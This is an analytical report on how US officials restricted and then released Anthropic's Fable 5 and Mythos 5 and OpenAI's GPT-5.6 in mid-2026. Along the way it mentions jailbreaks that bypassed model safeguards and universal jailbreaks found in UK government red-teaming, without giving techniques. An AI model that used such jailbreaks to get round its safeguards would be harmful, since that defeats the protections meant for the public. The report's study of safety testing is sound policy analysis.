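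The letter is good evidence of how the profession saw the shutdown, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported for the Associated Press that Moussouris had read Amazon's report and Stamos had reviewed an analysis of the research. It is unclear how many of the others had seen either.

### The return of the two models

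Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Lutnick joined by telephone from the G7 summit in France, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). He sent a second letter on Friday 26 June, two weeks after the directive (Mayer Brown incorrectly says one week). According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, without a licence, to its own foreign staff and to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026).

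Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had the stronger safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the underlying model, because they could check every organisation on a list, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter seen by Reuters, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic gives the same dates for the launch, the suspension, the end of the licence requirement and Fable 5's return in a notice to its Claude models that Willison reproduced in August.

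| Model and users | Went offline | Came back | Days offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, all customers | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| Mythos 5, organisations on the government's list | 12 June | 26 June at the earliest | at least 14 |
| Mythos 5, other Glasswing partners | 12 June | 1 July at the earliest | at least 19 |

Spencer Fane counts 18 days because it stops at the revocation. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) counts 19 because it runs to the day customers could use Fable 5 again. The third row is the least certain. On 30 June, after the controls had ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to the remaining partners in the United States and abroad. Officials therefore kept some influence over who received Mythos 5 after the legal requirement ended.

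Anthropic also accepted conditions. It had agreed to detect and address security risks in the two models, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models", Lutnick wrote in the letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company's own list of commitments is more specific:

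- early government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- prompt notice to officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that were in place when Commerce intervened.

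Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The law required such approval only for exports that Commerce had chosen to restrict, not for new models in general. In July, according to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. After his answer, a developer that declined to follow that path could reasonably expect a penalty, although the order itself contains none.

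### Security concern or existing quarrel

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave observers a reason to suspect retaliation. The two sides disagreed over contract terms that limited the use of Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In addition to the supply chain designation, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Sacks, who still sat on government advisory bodies, had repeatedly accused Anthropic of stoking fear of AI to get regulation that suited it, according to Fortune (2026).

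Some of what officials said in June had little to do with software. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor", one told Axios, adding that those who had argued for giving the company a chance now felt let down. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, short of a jailbreak-proof model, an "attitude fix" might be enough. Officials also objected that Anthropic had enlisted a security expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat". The directive's breadth also gives reason for suspicion, because concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence does not explain a ban on British customers.

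A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated". That denial proves little, but there is better evidence that the security concern was real. The warning came from a major Anthropic investor that stood to lose from a shutdown, and other companies called as well. The White House had also been repairing relations with Anthropic until then.

Officials say they had considered export controls before anyone raised the jailbreak. The White House says it threatened to impose them a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without any such threat. If the White House's account is right, its concern about China predated 12 June.

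The government's treatment of OpenAI also suggests that retaliation was not the whole explanation. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, yet it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request on the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. Officials were evidently prepared to restrict a powerful model regardless of who made it.

A security concern is therefore the likelier reason that officials intervened at all. Distrust of Anthropic may help explain why they moved so quickly to a worldwide order. One source told Axios that Anthropic's first position was that there was no real issue and it would do nothing, while another, close to the company, denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Officials who trusted Anthropic might have given it a weekend to build the new classifier. Another, simpler possible reason for the difference in treatment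 is that OpenAI agreed to a request made before its launch, whereas Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to customers and did not take it down when officials asked.

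## GPT-5.6 in June 2026: did the government delay the launch?

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on Friday 26 June 2026, the same day the Commerce Department let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. The series has three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Only about 20 customers could use them. OpenAI said the government had asked for this limit, and much of the press reported that the government had delayed the launch. The government probably did delay public access, but the evidence that officials made a request is much stronger than the evidence of when OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone.

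### What OpenAI said in public

The best evidence is OpenAI's launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch and that, "at their request", it was starting with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. It planned general availability "in the coming weeks". OpenAI published this on the day of the launch, when it needed the administration's goodwill and officials could easily have contradicted it.

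OpenAI did not describe the launch as delayed in the post, and it gave its own reason for going slowly. It said Sol was below the company's threshold for critical cyber risk, but that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model. Given that uncertainty and the model's large step up in capability, OpenAI said it was combining stronger safeguards with "a phased release". Someone reading only that passage would think the company had decided on its own to stage the release.

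Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that it was "bad news" that GPT-5.6 was launching in limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reproduces the statement. The claim of a delay depends heavily on Altman's statement because it is the clearest public account of what OpenAI would have done without the request. Altman knew the plan, but he also had some reason to blame Washington in front of disappointed customers, and he didn't say when the open launch would have taken place.

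### The memo and the unnamed sources

Altman had first told his staff about the limited preview at a Q&A on Wednesday 24 June, according to The Information, which cited two people familiar with the matter. It reported that he sent a memo the next day, saying that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" and that he hoped for a more general release a "couple of weeks later". Other outlets took the memo's wording from The Information, so their stories do not confirm it independently. OpenAI's post matched the memo on the request, the preview and the rough timing.

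Most of the remaining details come from unnamed sources. One told Axios that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the rollout while the administration built its testing framework. The offices were ONCD, which coordinates cyber policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Babu, summarising The Information's report for Reuters, described the request slightly differently, as coming out of conversations with the two offices. Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, also attributed the request to the White House and contrasted it with the directive against Anthropic, which came from the Commerce Department.

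Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model*, which relays The Information, reports that OpenAI staff had by then spent about a month previewing the model to agencies, including during Altman's visit to Washington in early June. The source who spoke to Axios said the work began before Anthropic withdrew its two models on 12 June. OpenAI therefore did not start consulting officials because of what happened to Anthropic, though that may have made it more willing to do as they asked. None of these accounts gives the date when officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch.

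Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly became involved late. O'Brien reported that Lutnick and Altman spoke about the release on Wednesday, the day of the staff Q&A. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, adds that OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials when Lutnick called and warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies.

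If that order of events is right, Lutnick wanted more offices to agree before OpenAI went ahead even with the limited preview, which was not his idea. SmarterX's *The U.S. Government Now Controls Who Gets GPT-5.6 Access* instead describes the call as a warning against a public release without sign-off, which would mean the call was about general availability. The difference matters because the two White House offices had no power to stop a launch, whereas Lutnick had used export law against Anthropic's models twelve days earlier. There is no report that he threatened to do so again, but Altman would have been aware of the earlier action.

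In its statement, the White House neither confirmed nor denied a request. An official told Gold that it continued "to collaborate with frontier AI labs to develop shared approaches" to the challenges of scaling the technology, and The Information received the same statement. In Anthropic's case, reporters saw a signed letter, but the June evidence on GPT-5.6 consists of what OpenAI said, a leaked memo and sources who may overlap.

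### Approval or notification

In the launch post, OpenAI described the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", but Altman wrote in the memo that officials were approving them one at a time.

Suppose OpenAI wanted to give a bank access to GPT-5.6. If it only had to notify the government, it could send officials the bank's name and switch on access without waiting for a reply, though officials could still object. If it needed approval, officials could keep the bank out by not answering. Approval of this kind also looks much like the "preclearance" that Executive Order 14409 says it does not authorise.

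Much of the press described the government's role as approval. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had approved each partner individually. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also said officials had approved the companies taking part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers first had to be cleared, but also included OpenAI's milder description, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. Whether that feedback amounted to approval depends on whether OpenAI was free to ignore it.

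The launch post says that OpenAI shared names with officials, and the memo says that it asked them for approval. Both can be true, because asking for approval of a name involves sharing it. Altman's public remarks support the memo. *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, a Reuters story in TechCentral, quotes him as writing on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." This complaint makes more sense if OpenAI needed approval than if it only sent officials a list.

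"Picking" may instead overstate the government's role, since OpenAI apparently proposed the names. Most likely, OpenAI put customers forward and did not admit any that officials objected to. A known case of the government rejecting a customer would settle the matter, but none of these reports mentions one. Outsiders could not ask the customers because OpenAI had not named them.

The company had a reason to prefer the softer wording, because a public statement that officials approved each customer would have embarrassed both it and the administration. The company was presenting its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, and the administration had just signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

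### Whether "delayed" is the right word

The wording of the news coverage shifted over two weeks. On 25 June Axios reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to "limit" the release. By 9 July, Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) said the administration had asked the company to "delay" its rollout. The Reuters story in TechCentral said OpenAI itself had announced a delay to the full launch, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* said the company had confirmed a delay. DW wrote that the White House had requested a delay. But OpenAI's post mentions a request for a limited preview, not for a postponement.

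The distinction makes little difference to ordinary customers, who have to wait if they are left out of a preview, but it matters for deciding what the government caused. That depends on whether officials made a request, what launch OpenAI had planned, and whether OpenAI would have staged the release anyway.

US officials did make a request to OpenAI. OpenAI and Altman both said so publicly, reporters had heard about it from their own sources the day before, and the White House did not deny it when several news organisations asked for comment. The wording of the request is much less certain, as is whether officials specified a number of customers or a length for the preview.

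The planned launch is harder to establish. Altman said that it was to be open, which most naturally means that everyone would have had the model on 26 June, but he could also have meant that OpenAI had planned an open launch for another day. Earlier reports do not help much. Windows Report's *GPT-5.6 Could Release This Month, Exact Date Unclear for Now*, published before the request became public, gave only an expected month.

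Several signs suggest that OpenAI might have staged the release even if the government had not asked. It cited the model's capabilities as a reason for a phased release. It had already restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited preview, and Anthropic had done the same with Mythos Preview in April. Axios indicated that OpenAI had thought a staggered release was possible but had not anticipated "severe restrictions" such as government approval of each customer and a limit of around 20 partners.

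Altman's statement suggests the opposite, and it is direct evidence of the plan, while the rest is inferred from OpenAI's reasons and habits. Both can be accurate, since OpenAI may have prepared for some staging in case officials wanted it while planning an open launch if they did not. The phased release in its post could then be an explanation written after the plan changed, or it could refer to looser measures, such as giving some users fewer cyber functions than others. Either way, the request made the first group of customers much smaller than OpenAI had intended, and it very probably made everyone else wait longer.

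### What the 13 days measure

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after 26 June. Before the release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a "green light" that the White House denied giving.

That is the gap between the limited preview and general availability. The delay the government caused is the gap between 9 July and the day OpenAI would have released the model to everyone if nobody had asked it to wait. Nobody outside the company and the government knows that day, and the answer changes a good deal with the assumption:

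| What OpenAI would have done without the request | General availability | Delay caused by the request |
|---|---|---|
| An open launch on 26 June | 26 June | 13 days |
| A one-week preview from 26 June | 3 July | 6 days |
| A two-week preview from 26 June | 10 July | none |
| An open launch a week earlier, on 19 June | 19 June | 20 days |

The first row fits Altman's statement best. The other three are only illustrations, though some evidence supports the two-week preview. OpenAI told reporters that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before the wider launch, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Two weeks from 26 June is 10 July, one day after the actual release. OpenAI may have needed that testing anyway, or it may have used a government-imposed wait to do more testing than it had planned. Altman told CNBC in July that the company had made "many changes"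 after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios. He evidently thought the time was somewhat useful, but a developer can also change a model's safeguards after release.

The last row allows for any delay before 26 June. By then, OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. If those meetings held up the launch, a count that starts at the preview leaves out that delay. There is no direct evidence that the meetings held up the launch.

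Some people also waited longer than others. The first 20 or so customers had the model on 26 June, and OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week. Some outsiders had used it well before that. Pietro Schirano, who runs the start-up MagicPath AI, wrote in July that he had been testing GPT-5.6 "for months". Theo Browne of T3 Chat mentioned a time "when we lost access to 5.6", but did not explain why in the part Axios quoted. If the government's request was the reason, some people who already had the model lost it because of the preview.

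### A request with no framework behind it

The Decoder wrote that the request probably stemmed from Executive Order 14409. The order may have encouraged officials to ask, but they could not have been applying its procedure, because the agencies had not yet designed it or decided which models it would cover. OpenAI made the same point in its post, calling the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases".

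The launch nonetheless roughly resembled what the order describes. Officials saw the model for about a month, then a small group of partners whose names the government knew received it, and finally the public did. Counting back a month from 26 June, the whole sequence took roughly six weeks. But OpenAI reportedly "previewed" the model, and the reports don't specify how much of that month officials spent testing it themselves. A few meetings and demonstrations would be much less access than the order describes.

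The order provides for joint selection of trusted partners, but not for officials to approve customers individually or decide when a preview should end. In June, OpenAI accepted limits that went beyond the order's text, before any of the order's processes existed. It also could not invoke a 30-day limit. According to Axios, the company said the government had expressed support for a broad release soon, barring any concerns that arose in the additional testing. This assurance included no date, and officials had not published a definition of what would count as a concern.

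### The security case for waiting

A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models that capable. Gold's source said that OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos.

OpenAI's published results partly support this. On ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, while producing about a third as much text. But Roytburg and Nolan judged that Sol appeared to lag slightly behind Mythos 5, the June version that Commerce had restricted. OpenAI also reported that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the code on which Google's Chrome runs, it found bugs and some of the building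 blocks of an attack but did not combine them into a complete, working attack on its own.

A preview could be justified even if Sol is less dangerous than Mythos 5. TechSpot reports the administration's view that a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. A preview also tests the safeguards under real use. OpenAI had spent over 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in Nvidia A100 chips, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, but such searches can miss weaknesses that people find. In Anthropic's case, Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within two days of Fable 5's general release. If one of 20 known customers found a similar weakness in GPT-5.6, OpenAI could fix it before releasing the model to the public.

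The preview also had benefits for legitimate users. OpenAI's filters can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. The company expected them to interrupt harmless work sometimes, and it wanted to use the preview to reduce those mistakes. But the 20 approved customers did not represent the people officials were worried about. They had little reason to attack the safeguards as hard as a criminal would, so two weeks without incident would be only modest evidence that the safeguards worked.

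The limits also covered more models than the security concerns seem to justify. Officials compared GPT-5.6 with Mythos, and that comparison fits Sol, but OpenAI also restricted Terra and Luna. It described Terra as roughly level with GPT-5.5, which was already on the market. Officials may have had a reason to include the two smaller models, since OpenAI reported strong gains in cyber capability for all three when they reasoned for longer. Neither officials nor OpenAI publicly explained in June why the smaller models were included.

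On Monday 22 June, four days before the GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6 percent on a cyber benchmark called CyberGym. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it rivalled Mythos and had met far less political resistance than Anthropic's models. If capability alone had decided the matter, officials should have objected to that release too. But OpenAI meant GPT-5.5-Cyber for security companies and researchers, whereas it wanted to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone. That difference would explain the milder reaction if officials cared about who would get a model as well as what it could do, as they apparently had with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

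### Why OpenAI agreed, and what it objected to

OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Altman had given his staff the same reason on the Wednesday, according to one of The Information's sources. The company could legally have launched without waiting, but Fable 5 had by then been offline for two weeks with no date for its return. A preview of a couple of weeks was a modest setback by comparison. The Center for American Progress considers it certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic, and calls the new system voluntary "in name only". OpenAI has not said that Anthropic's experience influenced its decision, but it very likely did.

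The company did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because the restrictions kept its best models from ordinary users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and cyber defenders. Excluding some defenders is the hardest of these restrictions for the government to justify, because the security argument for the preview was that it would help defenders. Those left off the list have to protect their systems without a model that some of their competitors are already using.

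Altman objected only to the government's part in choosing customers, according to SmarterX, and thought that a required preview period for extended testing by outside experts "is not a bad idea". His memo to staff called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model" and said OpenAI would work with the government and the rest of the industry on something more sustainable. Neither he nor the company objected to officials testing a model before its release. A fixed preview period would have met his complaint if OpenAI had chosen the customers, even if the public had still waited 13 days.

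## GPT-5.6 in July 2026: did the government approve the launch?

Late on Tuesday 7 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would make GPT-5.6 available to everyone that Thursday. Axios reported that the Trump administration had given the company a "green light". The White House responded that it had not given permission and that OpenAI did not need it. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because "approve" can mean several things. Officials almost certainly did not issue a permit, but they probably let OpenAI know that they no longer wanted the model held back.

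### The report and the denial

Axios attributed its report of the green light to a single unnamed source "familiar with the situation". It did not identify the official who gave the green light or specify whether it was in writing.

OpenAI wrote on X that the three models "will launch publicly this Thursday" and that it was "expanding preview access globally now", according to an AFP report in the Oman Observer, *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze*. The company gave no further details. OpenAI therefore began easing the preview limits that Tuesday, two days before general availability.

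Axios added the White House's reply to its story after publication. An official disputed that the administration had given a green light, approval or clearance, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said choices about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies", cited the executive order of 2 June, and described any tests or meetings as voluntary. Gizmodo headlined its own story *White House Denies Giving OpenAI ‘Green Light’ to Publicly Release Its Latest Model*.

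CNBC received much the same answer on 17 July, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' reprint of CNBC's article. A White House official said it did not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases, and repeated the sentence about timing and scope almost word for word. The repetition suggests a prepared position rather than two officials' separate recollections. Both statements relied on the rule that companies need no permission, and neither described what the government had told OpenAI in early July.

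Bloomberg also reported the claim of a green light on launch day. In *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, which Fortune carried, Smillie (2026) wrote that OpenAI itself "said it received a green light from US government leadership". Axios' story does not mention government leadership, so Bloomberg was probably not just repeating Axios. But Smillie neither quoted OpenAI's statement directly nor named who made it. If Axios' source also worked for OpenAI or spoke on its behalf, both reports rely on OpenAI's account.

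### What happened between the preview and the launch

According to Axios' source, CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI held meetings with government officials. The company also sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions.

Sam Altman confirmed the general outline in a television interview on 9 July. He said OpenAI had worked with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Bessent and National Cyber Director Cairncross (transcript in CNBC, 2026). He did not mention CAISI by name, but he praised the people "testing and red teaming these models" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and said the government's technical capability had impressed him.

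Altman also gave the only first-hand description of how the exchange worked. Officials "would test and find things", he said, and OpenAI would either accept that it had a problem and propose a fix, or reply that "this is actually, we think, a good behavior to have". He said the company made "many changes" but did not describe any of them. His remark about good behaviour suggests that OpenAI felt free to dispute findings, and that some of the discussion was about which requests the model should carry out.

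Eleven days passed between the start of the preview and the announcement. Only six were working days, counting the Tuesday of the announcement and excluding the Independence Day holiday. But officials had been seeing the model since about late May, so CAISI may have done much of its work before the preview began.

None of these accounts specifies which of the three models CAISI tested, whether the safeguards were on, what tasks it set, how the models scored, or what result would have led officials to object.

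OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, summarises evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and four private organisations (Irregular, SecureBio, METR and Apollo Research), but has no section on CAISI. The GPT-5.5 card had covered CAISI's cyber and biology evaluations. OpenAI does not explain the omission in the new card. The new results may have been classified, or CAISI may have finished too late for them to be included. Officials may also have wanted the results kept private, since there were reports in June that CAISI was under instructions not to publish its findings.

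The British results are the best available guide to what CAISI might have found. In the UK institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Sol did not finish a second simulation with stronger defences. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks if it already had access to them and someone directed it to attack. Irregular, however, judged Sol's offensive skills to be comparable to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger.

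The tests of the safeguards were more worrying, because the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing attacks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected that more testing would turn up similar ones. The testers could read the reasoning of the model that checks conversations for danger and see in real time how the filters had labelled each request. A criminal would lack this access and would probably need much longer.

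If CAISI tested the safeguards with similar access, it probably found universal jailbreaks too. In that case, officials would have given the green light knowing that the safeguards could be bypassed. That would be a looser standard than they applied to Claude Fable 5 in June, when they intervened over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow.

It is also hard to tell which of the "many changes" came from the government. Four private red-teaming organisations had access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June, and OpenAI says that they tested it for more than a month and that OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch. Their testing therefore lasted until at least 3 July, a week into the preview. OpenAI also said in the June version of the system card that it was still testing during the preview.

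OpenAI did measure one improvement to its safeguards, using the best universal jailbreak its own automated search had found. At first, an attacker with that jailbreak could complete 10 percent of the tasks in the CyberGym benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to zero. OpenAI credits its own testing for the improvement and does not say when it was made.

### Three meanings of "approved"

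When people say the government approved GPT-5.6, they could mean any of the following:

- **a legal permit**, which is a decision by an official with power over the release, without which the release would be unlawful;
- **the withdrawal of a request**, in which officials who had asked OpenAI to limit access tell it that the limit can end;
- **a statement of no objection**, in which officials finish their examination, raise no concerns and leave the next step to the company.

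There is no evidence that the government issued a permit for the launch. No statute requires one, and the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Commerce Department could have tried to create a requirement by sending OpenAI an export-control letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but there is no report that it did. The White House is right to deny that there was a permit.

The withdrawal of the June request best fits the events. When the preview began, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was working with the government "to get to general availability as fast as we can", in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. He would not have put it that way if OpenAI had felt free to end the preview whenever it liked. Tests and meetings followed, and OpenAI announced the launch on the same day that Axios' source spoke of a green light. OpenAI also reportedly said it had received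 a green light.

The denial does not rule this out. An official who regarded the preview as voluntary could truthfully say that nobody had granted permission, even if a colleague had called OpenAI to say the limit was no longer needed. The White House also did not deny making the June request. Its claim that decisions on scope rest "entirely" with companies is harder to reconcile with that request, which was about scope, and is true only in the sense that OpenAI could legally have refused.

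The government may also have stated only that it had no objection. OpenAI had said in June that the government supported a broad release soon if the additional testing raised no concerns. On those terms, OpenAI could have launched once the tests ended without concerns, and no one would have had to formally withdraw anything.

The difference between a withdrawn request and a lack of objection depends on what OpenAI would have done if officials had stopped replying. It would probably have waited, because Lutnick had reportedly warned the company in June not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, and Fable 5 had shown what could happen to a developer that officials thought had ignored them.

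| Meaning of "approved" | Evidence in July | Compatible with the denial? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal permit | None | No |
| Withdrawal of the June request | Axios' source, Bloomberg's account of what OpenAI said, and the order of events | Yes, if "permission" means a legal permit |
| Statement of no objection | The same evidence, plus the conditional support OpenAI described in June | Yes |

At most, the record supports the claim that, after tests and meetings, someone in the government told OpenAI that officials no longer wanted access limited, and OpenAI then released the model. It is not known who that was, whether the message was written, or whether it came with conditions.

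OpenAI's system card, like the White House, attributes the final decision to the company. It describes an internal report on the safeguards that informed a recommendation by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and "the company's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for general availability. The account does not mention the government, but this is weak evidence that officials had no say, because OpenAI was describing its own risk procedure, which it would have followed with or without government approval.

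A withdrawn request or a lack of objection gives a developer little security, as Anthropic had learned with Fable 5. Officials can repeat a withdrawn request the following week.

### Why each side preferred its own wording

The White House had a legal reason to avoid the word "approval". Five weeks earlier, Trump had signed the order disclaiming any licensing or preclearance requirement. If officials could grant permission, they could presumably also refuse it, and a company they refused could challenge their authority in court. The White House avoided the question of legal authority by describing the whole process as voluntary.

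Approval would also have made the administration partly responsible for what happened after the launch. The UK institute expected people to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If a criminal used one in a serious attack, the administration would have had to explain why it had publicly approved the model. If it had only offered voluntary tests, it could say that OpenAI had made the decision to release.

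The White House also faced political pressure. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, who had opposed the executive order, wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race" and warned against Americans bogging themselves down with rules. If the White House had openly approved each American release, it would have been easy to criticize on those grounds.

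OpenAI had customers to reassure. Fable 5 had disappeared three days after its launch, and any business planning to build on GPT-5.6 had to consider whether the same could happen again. Approval from government leaders made that seem less likely, and it would have made a later reversal more embarrassing for officials. Government testing also helps a company persuade customers that its models are safe and dependable. Altman told CNBC that he wanted OpenAI to be the "most dependable" partner for large companies, and he compared AI to air travel, where passengers want to assume that a plane is safe without having to ask whether anyone did the safety work.

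OpenAI didn't want to concede that it needed a licence. In June it had objected to the access process becoming a long-term default, and saying that GPT-5.6 had received a permit would have made it harder to release the next model without one. "Green light" was a convenient phrase because it conveyed official consent without implying that the law required it. In the interview, Altman called government testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair, quick", and he expected the next model to go through more smoothly. He did not say whether OpenAI would consider itself free to skip the process.

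Both sides were therefore describing the same events in the way that suited them. But inventing a green light would have been a considerable risk for OpenAI, because it depended on the goodwill of the officials who could contradict it. The White House later disputed the term "green light" and the need for permission, but not that CAISI had tested the model or that officials had met the company.

### How "green light" became "permission"

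The wording became stronger within hours. Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026), dated 7 July, said that the Commerce Department "has approved" a broad launch. Reuters attributed this to Axios, said it could not immediately verify the report, and noted that OpenAI, the White House and the department had not immediately responded. The version of the Axios story that includes the denial attributes the green light to the administration as a whole. Axios may have named the department in an earlier version, or Reuters may have inferred it from CAISI's role.

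Other outlets kept the attribution to Axios but changed the verb or the official body. Quartz (2026) wrote that the administration had "approved" the rollout. Holmberg (2026) wrote in DW's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had "cleared" it. The Hindustan Times stated without attribution that the administration had given OpenAI "permission". It also described the earlier request as a prohibition, writing that the administration "did not allow" a full release in June.

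These readings were understandable. In ordinary English, a green light means permission, and Axios' headline said the administration had lifted "restrictions", which implies it had imposed some. A week earlier, Lutnick had also used the word "approve" about Fable 5, which had actually been under a licence requirement, and reporters could easily have assumed that GPT-5.6 had gone through the same process.

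Some coverage omitted or contradicted the White House's denial even after it was issued. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) appeared on 9 July without mentioning it. The article referred to a "permission slip" and called GPT-5.6 the first big test of the framework in the executive order, although the agencies had not yet finished designing that framework. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* described the sign-off as mandatory, which the White House had denied. PULSE, a website that compiles summaries from headlines, stated that the administration had lifted its restrictions, even though its listed sources included Gizmodo's headline about the denial.

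Similarly, Quartz attributed to Altman a phrase that came from his CNBC interviewer, Julia Boorstin. She asked him what had happened in the "government approval process", and he replied that it had been "a very productive process". Quartz then reported that Altman said "the approval process" had involved Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross. He had named the three men, but the word "approval" was Boorstin's. He did not correct her, but that is only slight evidence that he agreed, since a chief executive on live television has little to gain from arguing over terms with the interviewer or the White House. Axios did not repeat "green light" in its own launch-day story and referred only to the government's request.

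The Center for American Progress later cited the green light as "formalizing the practice of government approval" for public releases. "Formalizing" is the wrong word, because nobody has published the message and the White House says it was not permission. But the Center's larger argument is that developers now face licensing in practice, which could be true without formal approval. That depends on whether a developer in OpenAI's position could have launched without hearing from officials first. The White House addressed only whether the law required OpenAI to wait.

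## The unpublished framework and the choice of early customers

On 17 July 2026, eight days after GPT-5.6 became generally available, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was taking control of which organisations could use new frontier models first. Until then, the public argument had mostly been about when models were released. Two and a half weeks later, officials showed selected companies the voluntary framework that was supposed to cover both timing and early access, but did not publish it.

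### Who would choose the first customers

CNBC's article, which ChinaTechNews reprinted, cites two unnamed people for its main claim, that the administration was dictating which companies and other organizations could have the latest models. It cites only one person for each of two more specific claims, possibly the same person both times. One is that a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could get new models. The other is that developers would in future need explicit government approval for their early rollout partners.

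A White House official repeated the answer given about GPT-5.6, that companies decide the timing and scope of releases. That is hard to reconcile with the executive order's clause on jointly selecting trusted partners. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* took that clause to mean that the administration would help choose the members of programmes like Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The official's reply is accurate only for developers that stay out of the framework, because those that join share the decision with the government.

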